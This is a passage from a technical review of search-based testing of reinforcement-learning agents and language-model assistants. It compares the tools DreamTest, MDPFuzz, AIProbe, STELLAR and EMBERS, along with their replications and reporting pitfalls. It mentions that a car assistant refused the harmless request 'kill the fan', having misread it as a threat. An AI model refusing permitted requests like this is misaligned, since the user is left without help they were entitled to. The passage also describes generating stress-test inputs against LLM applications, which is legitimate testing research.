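s = Σₜ (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₜ₋₁) · dₜ · yₜ

Suppose a short parking episode has a 10% chance of ending at step 1, a 50% chance of ending at step 2 if it gets that far, and otherwise ends at step 3. The overall chances of ending at steps 1, 2 and 3 are then 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If the failure probabilities at those steps are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the score is 0.02 + 0.27 + 0.405, or about 0.70. DreamTest averages this score over several predicted episodes. It uses the scores only to rank configurations, because failures were over-represented in the model's training and the scores are not true probabilities.

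Xu and colleagues then removed or changed parts of DreamTest to see which ones mattered. They scored each version's ranking of logged configurations by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of real failures among the top-ranked configurations as one goes down the list. A random order's score equals the failure rate.

| Version | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
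|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamTest | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| No predicted episode | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |
| Half-length episodes | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| One predicted episode instead of several | 0.121 | 0.187 | 0.283 |
| Highest failure probability instead of weighted sum | 0.039 | 0.191 | 0.217 |
| Best surrogate that sees only configurations | 0.074 | 0.178 | 0.263 |
| Random order | 0.026 | 0.070 | 0.115 |

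The most informative version skips the predicted episode and classifies the configuration directly from the trained world model's internal representation of it. In driving, this version scores below the best older surrogate, so DreamTest's whole advantage there depends on predicting the episode. In parking, it keeps more than half of the advantage, which suggests that learning from step-by-step records helps by itself. For the humanoid, predicting the episode makes almost no difference. Xu and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the configuration being the robot's starting pose, which largely determines whether it will fall.

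The drop for half-length episodes is less informative, because the failure predictor learned only from final steps and cannot be expected to judge an unfinished episode well. All these figures concern ranking, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how many new failures each reduced version would find.

The predicted episodes are rough. In driving, the typical error after 30 steps was 0.55, only slightly lower than the 0.60 from always predicting the average logged episode. A ranking can still be useful despite such errors, as long as dangerous configurations tend to score higher than safe ones.

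### Fifty simulator runs each

In the main comparison, every method proposed 50 configurations, and Xu and colleagues ran each once in the simulator. They repeated this ten times and counted novel failures, meaning failures in configurations that the training log does not list as failing. Three searches could use the surrogates: ranking, the genetic algorithm and the hill climber. Ranking takes the 50 top-scoring configurations from 3,000 new random ones, while the other two start from logged failures. Every surrogate in the table is an average of ten separately trained models.

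| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest, best search | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best rival surrogate, best search | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| DreamTest, ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| INDAGO's surrogate, ranking | 2.7 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| Random testing | 0.5 | 4 at most | under 1 |

DreamTest's lead over the best competing method is statistically significant in parking and driving but not on the humanoid (p = 0.10). MDPFuzz, which runs every candidate in the simulator, did about as badly as random testing.

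A tester would not know beforehand which search to pair with DreamTest. Hill climbing was best in parking, and ranking was best in driving, where the genetic algorithm found only 3.8 novel failures. On the humanoid, DreamTest found 21.5 novel failures when it averaged ten world models, compared with at most 12.7 when it used a single model.

Random testing found surprisingly few failures in driving. The finished agent failed on 12.8% of logged tracks when Xu and colleagues re-ran them, so 50 similar tracks should produce about six failures. Random testing found fewer than one, which suggests that its tracks were easier than those in the log. DreamTest's advantage over random testing in driving may therefore depend heavily on how the generator draws its tracks.

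DreamTest saves simulator runs but needs computing time to train its world models. One model takes between 20 minutes and an hour, and the tester needs ten. Ranking 3,000 configurations then takes about 30 seconds. The hill climber needed 30 to 40 hours for the driving agent, mostly because it kept failing to build valid roads. For the parking agent, 50 random runs of ten seconds each take about eight minutes. A tester with a simulator this fast could make well over a thousand random runs in the time it takes to train the ten models one after another, and would find a dozen or so novel failures at a rate of 0.5 per 50 runs. DreamTest is worth using when each run is slow or needs a person to supervise it, or when the tester will use the same models many times.

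### How new is a new failure?

Xu and colleagues treat two configurations as the same only if all their numbers match after rounding to four decimal places. If the log contains a parking failure with heading 0.5000, an otherwise identical failure with heading 0.5001 counts as novel, although the car's heading differs by less than a twentieth of a degree. The rule also compares each proposed configuration only with the log, so two of the 50 could be near-copies of each other and both would count.

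This matters most for searches that start from logged failures, since they can produce a "novel" failure by slightly changing an old one. DreamTest's 14.5 parking failures came from such a search. Ranking starts from fresh random configurations, which are unlikely to fall that close to a logged failure, so its results are more convincing. With ranking, DreamTest still found significantly more novel failures than INDAGO's surrogate on all three agents, and in parking it found about 13 times as many as random testing. That seems a fairer figure than the hill climber's 29 times.

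To check whether the novel failures were varied, Xu and colleagues clustered the recorded runs by the car's path in parking, the height of the humanoid's torso, and the car's distance from the middle of the road in driving. Because the result depends on the number of clusters, they tried every number from 2 to 40. DreamTest with ranking found failures that covered the most clusters at almost every number in parking and on the humanoid, and at the larger numbers in driving.

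Some failures that count as novel under the novelty rule still fall into the same cluster. In driving, DreamTest's genetic algorithm found 3.8 novel failures per run, but they covered only 1.1 clusters on average, so nearly all of them were the same accident. With ranking, 12.2 failures covered 4.8 clusters.

However, coverage tends to rise with the number of failures. A method that finds 12 failures will usually reach more clusters than one that finds 6, even if both draw from the same mix of failures. Comparing equal numbers of failures from each method would separate the variety of failures from their number.

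The clusters may also split one fault or merge several. Xu and colleagues pad short runs with zeros so that all records have the same length. In parking, a position of zero is the centre of the car park, so a car that crashes early appears to jump there and stay. Two crashes with the same cause can then look different only because one happened later. Torso height may instead merge different faults, because a robot that trips over its left foot may sink in exactly the same way as one that trips over its right. Xu and colleagues accept that novelty and clusters are only stand-ins for distinct faults. Retraining the agent on one cluster and testing it on the others would give better evidence about causes.

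### Using what makes the task hard

A tester who has no training log may still know which situations are difficult. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses this knowledge in a method called Prior Random Testing. For each number in a configuration, the tester names the value that should make the task hardest. In Cart Pole these are extreme values, such as a starting position far from the centre and a high starting speed. In Mountain Car the hardest start should be at the bottom of the valley with no speed. For the parking agent, a tester might choose a car that faces away from the goal.

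The method then spreads its tests evenly but begins with the difficult values. It builds each new test one number at a time, starting with the number whose existing values leave the widest gap. If earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the midpoint of the largest gap between two of them is 0.5, which is 0.2 from the nearest value, while the end of the scale, 1, is 0.3 away. The next test therefore uses a value close to 1. For the next number, the method looks only at earlier tests with similar values for the number it has just chosen, and fills the widest gap among them. This procedure favours the ends of each scale, so if the hardest value lies in the middle, as in Mountain Car, a simple formula swaps the ends and the middle.

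The experiments used well-trained agents that failed in only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The study checked that even the hardest configurations were solvable, and measured how many tests each method needed to reach the first failure, averaged over 20 attempts.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
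| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz (guided mainly by reward) | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |

Spreading tests out without knowing where the failures lie can at best halve the number that random testing needs. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad, Prior Random Testing needed about 87% fewer tests than random testing, so most of the gain must come from the tester's guess about difficulty. The humanoid result is weaker evidence that such guesses help. With 112 failures in 100,000 tests, random testing should need about 890 tests on average to find a failure. The humanoid result of 525 tests is only 41% below that, a reduction that spreading alone could in principle achieve.

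Rewards helped the search in some tasks but not in others. Cart Pole's rewards were uniform, so they gave no guidance. In Lunar Lander, some safe starts earn low rewards, which draws the search towards them. In Mountain Car, low-reward starts surround the failures, and MDPFuzz needed less than a quarter as many tests as Prior Random Testing. The tester's guess about where failures would occur was also slightly off in Mountain Car, since they lay to the right of the valley floor.

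Prior Random Testing has not been compared with INDAGO or DreamTest, which need training logs. Its humanoid task differs from theirs, with smaller changes to the starting pose and a limit of 1,000 steps. Prior Random Testing suits a customer who can run a finished agent in a simulator but knows nothing about its training.

The study also mapped the failures of nine agents, three for each task except the humanoid, trained with eight algorithms. Agents trained for the same task tended to fail in similar places, in compact blocks near the difficult values. Researchers had long seen this kind of pattern in numerical programs, and it supports using difficulty as a guide for testing agents whose training is unknown. But some failures were isolated points far from any difficult value. A tester who tried only the hardest starts would miss them, and even Prior Random Testing reaches them only by spreading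 its tests across the whole range.

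## Replications and audits of reported failures

MDPFuzz found few, if any, more failures than random testing in most of the simulator experiments above, although its designers had reported more than 80 crashes for each agent they tested. Other researchers have since repeated those experiments. Auditors of other tools have re-run logged failures, repeated the same test many times, and checked whether the tasks that agents failed were possible.

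### How MDPFuzz chooses its tests

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) presented a fuzzer for agents that needs the states and total reward of each run, but no weights, Q-values or training log.

1. Fill a pool with random starting states and measure how sensitive the agent is to small changes in each.
2. Pick a start from the pool, favouring those with high sensitivity.
3. Change it slightly, check that it is still valid, and run the agent.
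4. If the agent crashes, record the failure. Otherwise, add the new start to the pool if it earned less reward than the old one or led to an unfamiliar sequence of states.
5. Go back to step 2 until the time runs out.

The sensitivity of a start is

|r − r′| / ‖Δs‖

where r is the total reward from that start, r′ is the reward after a small random change, and ‖Δs‖ is the size of the change. Suppose that turning the parking agent's car from heading 0.50 to 0.52 lowers the reward from −10 to −14. The sensitivity is then 4/0.02 = 200, and MDPFuzz picks this start four times as often as one with a sensitivity of 50.

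To recognise unfamiliar runs, MDPFuzz estimates a probability density, which is high for states that earlier runs often visited and low elsewhere. The density of a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is

p(s₀) × ∏ₜ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

Each fraction is the density of the next state given the current one. MDPFuzz computes these densities from two Gaussian mixtures (weighted sums of bell-shaped curves), one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. In an example from the paper, a new run has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so MDPFuzz adds its starting state to the pool. It then updates the mixtures, which raises the density of that run to 0.048, and similar runs no longer count as unfamiliar. The mixtures serve the same purpose as an archive in novelty search but are much faster. Comparing one driving run with 1,000 stored runs took 54 seconds, while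 computing its density took 0.25 seconds.

In 12-hour experiments, MDPFuzz found between 81 and 162 crashes per agent, averaged over three repetitions. A version guided only by reward found far fewer, which Pang and colleagues took as strong evidence for the density model. They did not compare either version with random testing.

### Repeating the experiments

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, first ran the published code and then wrote their own version from the paper's description. They found several problems in the published code:

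- In Coop Navi, where three agents have to reach landmarks without colliding, the pool stored a reference to the live state instead of a copy. The state changed as the episode ran, so the pool filled up with the final states of finished episodes.
- The Coop Navi code also computed the altered starts for measuring sensitivity but never used them.
- In Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, about 20% of the mutations changed nothing.
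- The code included the reward-only version for only one of the four tasks, and there it still computed densities that it never used.

The original experiments had a time limit, so computing unused densities left less time for testing. When Mazouni and colleagues asked about the missing versions, Pang and colleagues suggested changing only the condition that decides which tests to keep. A reward-only version made this way still spends much of its time computing densities it doesn't use. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the original comparison used such a version.

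Without the density calculations, the reward-only version usually ran as many tests as the full tool in less than half the time. With the bugs fixed, it found more failures than the full tool on three of the four tasks. With the pool bug left in, the Coop Navi results resembled the original ones, so the bug was probably present in Pang and colleagues' experiments.

For the second experiment, Mazouni and colleagues used their own code and added Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, a grid world in which the agent carries passengers. They ran each method for 5,000 tests and repeated this five times, or three times in the driving simulator CARLA. Fixing the number of tests helps the density model, because its computing time no longer reduces how many tests it can run. Even so, the reward-only version found at least as many failures on all seven tasks, including 175% more on ACAS Xu, an aircraft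 collision-avoidance task, and 33% more in CARLA. The density model more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulator itself is slow.

The sizes of these two gains are uncertain. The reward-only version's results on ACAS Xu varied widely between repetitions. In CARLA, each experiment had only three repetitions, and the full tool did better in the first experiment.

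Badly chosen settings don't seem to explain the density model's poor results. Mazouni and colleagues tried 20 combinations of the number of curves and the update speed, and none justified using the model. They also tried three density thresholds, which made little difference because most densities were close to zero or infinite. Products of many factors tend to be extreme. For example, 400 factors of 1.05 multiply to about 300 million, and 400 factors of 0.95 to about a billionth. This makes it hard to distinguish a slightly unusual run from a very unusual one by its density.

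Mazouni and colleagues' count of failing tests does not measure variety, however, which the density model was also meant to add. They also drew two-dimensional maps of the failures, which show little difference between the methods on four tasks. In CARLA and Coop Navi, the failures from random testing were widely scattered, while those from both fuzzers clustered. The maps give no sign that the density model adds variety, but they are weak evidence because they lose so much detail. The CARLA map, for example, reduces 406 dimensions to two.

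### Lunar Lander and rare failures

Both fuzzers beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, Lunar Lander, all three methods found about the same number of failures. Mazouni and colleagues fixed the landscape, so the tester controlled only the sideways and vertical force on the spacecraft at the start. They ran the agent from four million evenly spaced starts to map its failures, and estimated a failure rate of roughly 0.5%. At that rate, 5,000 random tests would find about 25 failures.

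The failures were concentrated in parts of the map, especially one corner, so the fuzzers should have done better. Mazouni and colleagues had suspected that the failures were spread evenly, which would have left no pattern for a search to learn. They see the fuzzers' poor performance as a limitation of searching by mutation but do not identify its cause. The reward may be part of the cause, since low rewards also led the search towards safe starts in the Lunar Lander experiments of *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, although the agents there were different.

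This exception may be more informative than the six successes for someone testing a well-trained agent, because Mazouni and colleagues describe it as by far the hardest of their testing tasks. Xu and colleagues report similar results for parking, where 50 tests exposed an average of 0.5 new failures with MDPFuzz, 0.7 with the reward-only version and 0.5 with random testing. But 50 tests are only a hundredth of the replication's budget, and a fuzzer needs some of them to fill its pool.

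### Outdated labels

Xu and colleagues re-ran most of the logged configurations once with the finished agent, on the parking, humanoid and driving tasks.

| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations re-run | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Logged failures that now passed | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Logged passes that now failed | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Share of labels that changed | 2.0% | 7.9% | 10.0% |
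| Failure rate in the log | 2.6% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| Failure rate when re-run | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |

Comparing how many configurations changed from fail to pass with how many changed from pass to fail helps distinguish outdated labels from chance variation. If each configuration had a fixed probability of failing and the two runs differed only by chance, both changes would be equally likely.

The humanoid's split of 439 to 406 is compatible with that, since chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four. Parking's split of 71 to 20 is too uneven to fit, so most of those labels were probably outdated. Biagiola and Tonella repeated each test for the humanoid and driving agents but not for parking, which also suggests that the parking simulator gives repeatable results.

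The driving result is more surprising because more tests changed from pass to fail than from fail to pass. Chance would produce such an uneven split only about once in 200 times. The finished agent may have become worse on some tracks while learning others.

Equal numbers in both directions don't prove that chance was responsible, because an agent can also improve on some configurations and get worse on as many others. Repeated runs would settle this. If the finished humanoid agent fails a configuration in five of ten runs, its result depends on chance. If it passes all ten despite a logged failure, the label is probably outdated, or the original failure was a rare accident. Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once and acknowledge that the new labels are still noisy.

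The outdated labels did not change which surrogate came first. In parking, DreamTest's ranking score fell from 0.156 to 0.120 with the new labels, but the score for a random order also fell, from 0.026 to 0.014. DreamTest therefore scored about six times as high as a random order on the old labels and nearly nine times as high on the new ones.

### Failures that were already in the log

Several of the searches start from logged failures and have no safeguard against proposing the same configurations again. In driving, DreamTest's genetic algorithm proposed 50 configurations, of which an average of 36.8 failed. Of these, 33.0 exactly matched failures in the log, so 3.8 were new. Ranking fresh random configurations with the same surrogate found 12.2 new failures. If repeats are counted, the genetic algorithm appears to find three times as many failures as ranking, although it found less than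 a third as many new ones.

A developer could get most of that raw count without a search. When Xu and colleagues re-ran logged failures on the finished driving agent, it still failed on about 62% of them, so re-running 50 would produce about 31 failures.

Earlier evaluations did not separate new failures from old ones. Biagiola and Tonella's genetic algorithm, which also started from logged failures, produced 42 driving failures out of 100, but an unknown number may have been replays of those logged failures. Replays shouldn't count as discoveries, though they are useful for checking whether a weakness remains after retraining.

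### Simulators that change their verdict

Some driving simulators give different results when the same system repeats the same test. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran each test several times and recorded its fitness values f₁ to fₙ, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle. They define two kinds of flakiness:

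- Soft flakiness is the spread of the values, max(f₁, …, fₙ) − min(f₁, …, fₙ).
- Hard flakiness means that the verdict changes, so at least one value lies above the failure threshold and at least one lies at or below it.

If a car clears a cyclist by 40 cm in one run and 90 cm in the next, both runs pass, but the soft flakiness is 50 cm. If the car hits the cyclist in a third run, the test is also hard flaky.

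The share of tests that were hard flaky ranged from 1% to 74%, depending on the requirement and on which of five combinations of simulator and driving system was used. The rate was lowest for the combination that checked only whether the car kept to its lane. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that 43.6% of benchmark scenarios in the CARLA simulator were flaky, and collisions with other vehicles were among the most affected results. Only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky in another simulator, MetaDrive. The two simulators ran different driving systems on different scenarios, so the choice of simulator may account for only part of this gap.

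A simulator can include randomness on purpose, for example to imitate unpredictable drivers, and a tester can repeat a run by fixing the random seed. Osikowicz and colleagues focus on unintended randomness, which a fixed seed does not necessarily remove. Game engines run many calculations in parallel, and the order in which these finish can vary. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also mentions physics calculations and image rendering as possible causes.

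To see how much flakiness affects failure counts, Amini and colleagues compared two versions of random testing. One ran each test once, and the other ran it several times and kept the worst result. The second version found between 12 and 888 more failures. Extra runs can only add failures under this rule. A test that fails 10% of the time has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. Under Biagiola and Tonella's rule, which requires failure in more than half of ten runs, the same test would almost never count. Two studies could therefore report very different numbers of failures for the same agent on the same tests.

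Neither rule suits every purpose. A car that hits a cyclist in one run out of ten has a serious problem if the variation between runs resembles small differences on a real road. But Amini and colleagues also describe a CARLA test in which the car suddenly left the road, crossed a car park and hit a building in one run, while another run was uneventful. The simulator may cause a crash like that, and it may never happen to a real car.

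Re-running every test takes time, so Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run. On three of the combinations, the classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 82% to 96%. A tester could use such a classifier to choose which tests to repeat. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) instead discarded 1% to 5% of its tests as flaky. Discarding them gives cleaner data but may remove the situations the car barely handles.

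### Could any agent have succeeded?

A failure can be exactly reproducible even when the agent is not at fault. Pang and colleagues tried to rule this out in advance by limiting the starting states. In CARLA, for example, they started the car at rest so that it could avoid a crash by staying put. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, check each task separately with their tool AIProbe.

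AIProbe generates varied tasks by dividing the range of each setting into equal bins and sampling from every bin. A planner then tries to solve each task by running sequences of actions in the simulator, without using the agent. AIProbe attributes a failure to the agent if the planner solved the task, and to the environment if the planner found no solution. The table shows averages over 10,000 tasks per domain, with undamaged agents.

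| | Solvable | Impossible | Agent failed a solvable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava (reach a goal without stepping in lava) | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 9,975 | 25 | 263 |
| Coop Navi | 9,939 | 48 | 98 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 |

In Lava, the agent solved every solvable task, so all 6,815 of its failures came from impossible ones. This casts doubt on other Lava failure counts. Mehta and colleagues report 2,212 failures for MDPFuzz and about 214,000 for CureFuzz, a variant of MDPFuzz that replaces the density model with a curiosity reward. Neither count separates out impossible tasks, which probably account for most of these failures. The finding that AIProbe uncovers more distinct Lava failures than MDPFuzz is also doubtful, because all of AIProbe's failures there came from impossible tasks.

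If AIProbe's planner finds a plan, the task is solvable, but a failed search proves a task impossible only if the planner has tried everything. In Lava, exhaustive breadth-first search gave exactly the same totals as the planner, so those results are convincing. In one comparison on Flappy Bird, the planner classified 817 tasks as impossible, while breadth-first search confirmed only 20 as impossible and ran out of time on 8,569. The planner left about 7,700 of the 10,000 Flappy Bird tasks undecided.

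AIProbe's planner can try many action sequences in the simulator and keep one that works. A driving agent that sees only what its camera shows can't do this, so it may fail a solvable task without making an unreasonable decision. The planner also needs the same actions to have the same result every time, so it can't check whether tasks are solvable in Bipedal Walker or in a driving simulator whose results vary between runs.

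Mehta and colleagues also tested agents with deliberate defects, such as missing information about lava. The defective Lava agents failed about 2,100 solvable tasks, as expected. On ACAS Xu, however, the defective agents failed less often than the original, with 96 to 125 failures instead of 263, because they flew faster and happened to avoid collisions. The ACAS Xu figures need some caution, since the paper's counts for the original agent range from 54 to 483 between tables and are hard to reconcile, but a low failure count clearly does not show that an agent is free of defects.

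### What a comparison should report

Because replays and near-copies inflate raw failure counts, a sound comparison reports how many tests each search proposed, how many failed, how many of the failures were new, and how many clusters of similar behaviour the new failures covered. It also needs:

- **The finished agent's results.** Labels from training can describe an agent that no longer exists.
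- **The number of runs per test and the rule for combining them.** Publishing the share of runs that failed is better still, since readers can then apply their own rule. Even ten runs leave some doubt, because a test that fails a quarter of the time passes ten in a row about 6% of the time.
- **Evidence that the failed tasks were solvable.** A plan that works is enough, and tasks that the planner could not decide should have their own column.
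- **Both the number of simulator runs and the total time.** A method with heavy calculations can look good on one and poor on the other.
- **Simple alternatives with the same budget.** These should include random testing and, if there is a log, re-running its failures. If a tool has several parts, a version without the newest part should be among them, with the unused calculations actually removed.

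## Experiments on finished software: language-model applications and a Go program

The reality gap mostly disappears when the system under test is software, because the tester can run the finished product or a close prototype. It is still unclear whether anyone would give the software the test inputs in actual use, and whether the oracle judges the outputs correctly. Both questions are hard to answer for applications built on a large language model, a network that generates text, because their inputs and outputs are ordinary sentences.

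### Breeding requests for a restaurant

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) presented STELLAR, a search-based tool for testing language-model applications. Sorokin also led the valet-parking study, and several of the researchers work at BMW. Their main example is a car assistant that finds places to go, such as an Italian restaurant rated at least 4.

1. Choose values for 13 features. Some describe the content of the request (type of venue, cuisine, rating, price, parking, payment) and some its style, such as politeness or slang. Others add disturbances: missing words, fillers like "hm", and words that sound alike, which imitate speech-recognition errors.
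2. Encode the values as numbers. If they have a natural order, each value's position, counted from zero, is divided by the number of values. A rating of 4 from the list 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 becomes 1/4 = 0.25. Unordered values just get their position, such as 0 for a hospital and 1 for a bar.
3. Remove combinations that make no sense, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop.
4. Have a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write a request of at most 12 words with these features, guided by ten examples.
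5. Send the request to the assistant and score its answer.
6. Breed new combinations from the low-scoring ones with a genetic algorithm and go back to step 3.

The 13 features allow about 11.7 million combinations, while a two-hour run has time for about 900 tests.

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) extends the tool to STELLAR-D. Like DeepJanus, STELLAR-D rewards distance from an archive, which here holds failures, and replaces some of the tests that did not fail with new random ones. It compares requests by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several random candidates for each replacement and keeps the one farthest from the archive, much as adaptive random testing does.

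An answer gets two scores between 0 and 1, and the test fails if either is below 0.75. The first concerns the wording:

0.55 × relevance + 0.30 × directness + 0.15 × follow-up

Follow-up means the assistant offers a next step, such as directions. The second score measures how well the best venue in the answer matches the request, with the type of venue counting double.

These rules can give odd results. Suppose a driver asks for an Italian restaurant rated 4 and gets a Chinese one rated 4. If the tool divides the weighted sum by the total weight, the match is (2 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75, which passes. An answer that names the right restaurant and offers directions but is far too wordy scores 0.55 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.70, which fails. A driver might disagree with BMW's experts, who considered both scores equally important.

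### More failures or more kinds of failure

Sorokin and colleagues tested five systems: open-source and BMW versions of the navigation assistant, open-source and BMW versions of an assistant that controls windows, lights and heating, and language models on their own. Using different language models in these systems gave 18 configurations. They report over a million tests, but the 48 days of running time they give would allow about 576 two-hour runs, or about 520,000 tests at 900 per run.

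To measure variety, they clustered the failures from all methods by the embeddings of the request and the answer. They then drew equal-sized samples from each method's failures and counted the clusters each sample covered. In the table, the first figure is the number of failures per run, averaged over three language models, and the second is the share of clusters covered.

| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Random |
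|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, open-source | 136 / 75% | 89 / 84% | 91 / 86% | 50 / 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 / 94% | 143 / 98% | 147 / 99% | 125 / 94% |
| Car control, open-source | 90 / 47% | 56 / 47% | 50 / 50% | 25 / 54% |

On these three systems, STELLAR-DS found 25% to 45% fewer failures than STELLAR. Averaged over all five systems, STELLAR-DS and random sampling each covered 78% of the clusters, while STELLAR-D covered 77% and STELLAR covered 72%.

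STELLAR-DS tied with random sampling when equal samples of their failures were compared for variety. But a tester keeps all the failures, and STELLAR-DS found nearly twice as many as random sampling on the open-source navigation system, so its full set probably covers more clusters.

The clusters are weaker evidence because, as in the image studies, embeddings both guide STELLAR-D and define the clusters. An assistant that ignores ratings would fail on requests for bars and on requests for museums, and these failures could easily end up in two clusters despite having the same cause.

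Search hardly helped in tests of BMW's car-control assistant. STELLAR-DS found 147 failures per run and random sampling found 144, and both reached 96% coverage. The language model inside the assistant mattered far more. Random sampling found about 281 failures with GPT-4o and 32 with GPT-5.

The remaining case study looked for unsafe answers from six language models. STELLAR again found the most failures, and random sampling covered the most clusters.

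### When a language model is the oracle

Simple rules can't determine whether an answer is relevant or too wordy, so STELLAR has GPT-4o-mini rate the wording. The model makes mistakes. When Sorokin and colleagues compared its ratings with human labels, its F1 score was 0.71 for navigation, 0.79 for safety and 0.96 for car control.

A judge's F1 score limits how far its failure count can be off, but does not show whether the count is too high or too low. The limit holds if the score treats failures as the class to detect and the judge is as accurate on the answers from the search as on those used to compute the score. With an F1 score of F, the true number of failures for every 100 reported lies between 100 × F/(2 − F), if the judge misses none, and 100 × (2 − F)/F, if it makes no false reports.

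| Task | F1 | True failures per 100 reported |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.71 | 55 to 182 |
| Safety | 0.79 | 65 to 153 |
| Car control | 0.96 | 92 to 108 |

Even when the total number of failures is right, individual reports can be wrong. If the navigation judge makes as many false reports as it misses real failures, then for every 100 failures it reports, 29 are false and it misses 29 real ones. For navigation and car control, this applies only to the wording score. The other score needs no judge because it compares the venues or the state of the car with the request.

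The navigation figure is uncertain because it rests on only 30 exchanges, each rated by ten people at BMW. The raters agreed reasonably well on relevance and follow-up (0.62 and 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but less on directness (0.43), so a judge can't be very accurate on directness.

False reports also become a larger share of all reports as the product improves. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. In 900 tests with 180 bad answers, the judge reports 162 real failures and 36 false ones. If a better assistant gives 18 bad answers, the judge reports about 16 real failures and 44 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of its reports are wrong.

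Search probably amplifies the judge's errors. When the judge wrongly marks down a good answer, the genetic algorithm treats it as a failure and generates similar requests. The judge may therefore be wrong more often on the failures a search finds than on the exchanges used to check the judge, and some of STELLAR's lead over random sampling may come from these errors. People could test this by judging a random sample of each method's reported failures.

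### Would a driver say that?

Two experts who had not helped develop the tool considered 93.5% of 50 generated navigation requests valid, and 96% of the car-control requests. Invalid requests may be more common among the reported failures, since an assistant is more likely to fail on a garbled request.

Some of the published car-control failures are convincing. In one, the assistant was asked to turn off two lights and set the seat heating to low, but it changed only the seat heating. In another, it refused a request to "kill the fan", probably because it misread the slang as a threat.

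Other reported failures are debatable. One request was to "drop the temperature 25 degrees", which could mean *to* 25 degrees or *by* 25 degrees. The assistant asked whether to set it to 25, and the paper lists this as an unnecessary question. In another case, the assistant closed the windows, supposedly without being asked. But the paper also uses the same answer to illustrate a different type of failure, and in that example the request ends with a complaint that the windows are wide open. If both examples come from the same test, closing the windows was sensible.

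The first study gives the best evidence that the failures matter in practice. Sorokin and colleagues sorted the failures of BMW's navigation assistant into nine types and showed them to an expert with seven years' experience of testing such systems. The expert confirmed that all nine can occur in the assistant and considered most of them severe. Earlier testing had often found six of the types, and had found a seventh in other circumstances. In one of the two new types, a disturbance in the request leads the assistant to misread the name of a place. In the other, the assistant gives the driver technical text, such as an instruction to apply a payment filter.

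Finding types of failure that testers already knew helps confirm that STELLAR finds real weaknesses, and the two new types show that it can also find ones they didn't know. Sorokin and colleagues also conclude that STELLAR is especially good at finding uncommon failures, but their figures don't support this. STELLAR found 83% and 60% of the failures of the two new types, and between 79% and 91% of those of several familiar types. The expert's opinion also isn't evidence of how often drivers would run into any of these failures.

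### Research agents and lost clues

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EMBERS*, tested agents that answer difficult questions by breaking them into subquestions, searching the web and combining what they find. They first collected 1,932 recorded runs from three such systems and examined 384 failed ones by hand. In 65.6% of these, the agent made its first uncorrected error while writing its subquestions. In 24.2% the error came during the web search, and in 10.2% during the final reasoning, for instance when an agent found all the facts but added them up wrongly.

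EMBERS has nine rules for changing a question without changing its answer, based on nine identified kinds of defect. One rule replaces a name with an indirect description, and another adds true but irrelevant background. A language model applies the rule and checks facts on the web. Some rules change one of the agent's search queries partway through a run and let the agent continue from there. EMBERS therefore needs recorded runs and an agent that can resume them, which is more access than a strict black-box tester has.

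EMBERS starts from questions that the agent answered correctly in all three attempts, changes them, and reports a failure when the agent gets a changed version wrong. A language-model judge compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. In 16 experiments of 24 hours each, EMBERS reported 8,340 failures, 3.21 times as many as the next best tool, DR-Arena. Diversity contributed little. When Li and colleagues removed the part that favours varied questions for further changes, in four settings, EMBERS reported 4.59% fewer failures.

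They also had people check 384 of the changed questions, with these results:

- 93.5% still asked for the same information.
- 88.8% still contained everything needed to reach the reference answer.
- The judge was right about 88.0% of the answers, and its errors were spread about evenly between passes and failures.

Only 28% of DR-Arena's questions still asked for the original information, so marking responses to them against the original answers makes little sense. A tool that only paraphrases questions is a fairer comparison because it kept the meaning in 99% of cases. EMBERS reported 7.87 times as many failures as that tool.

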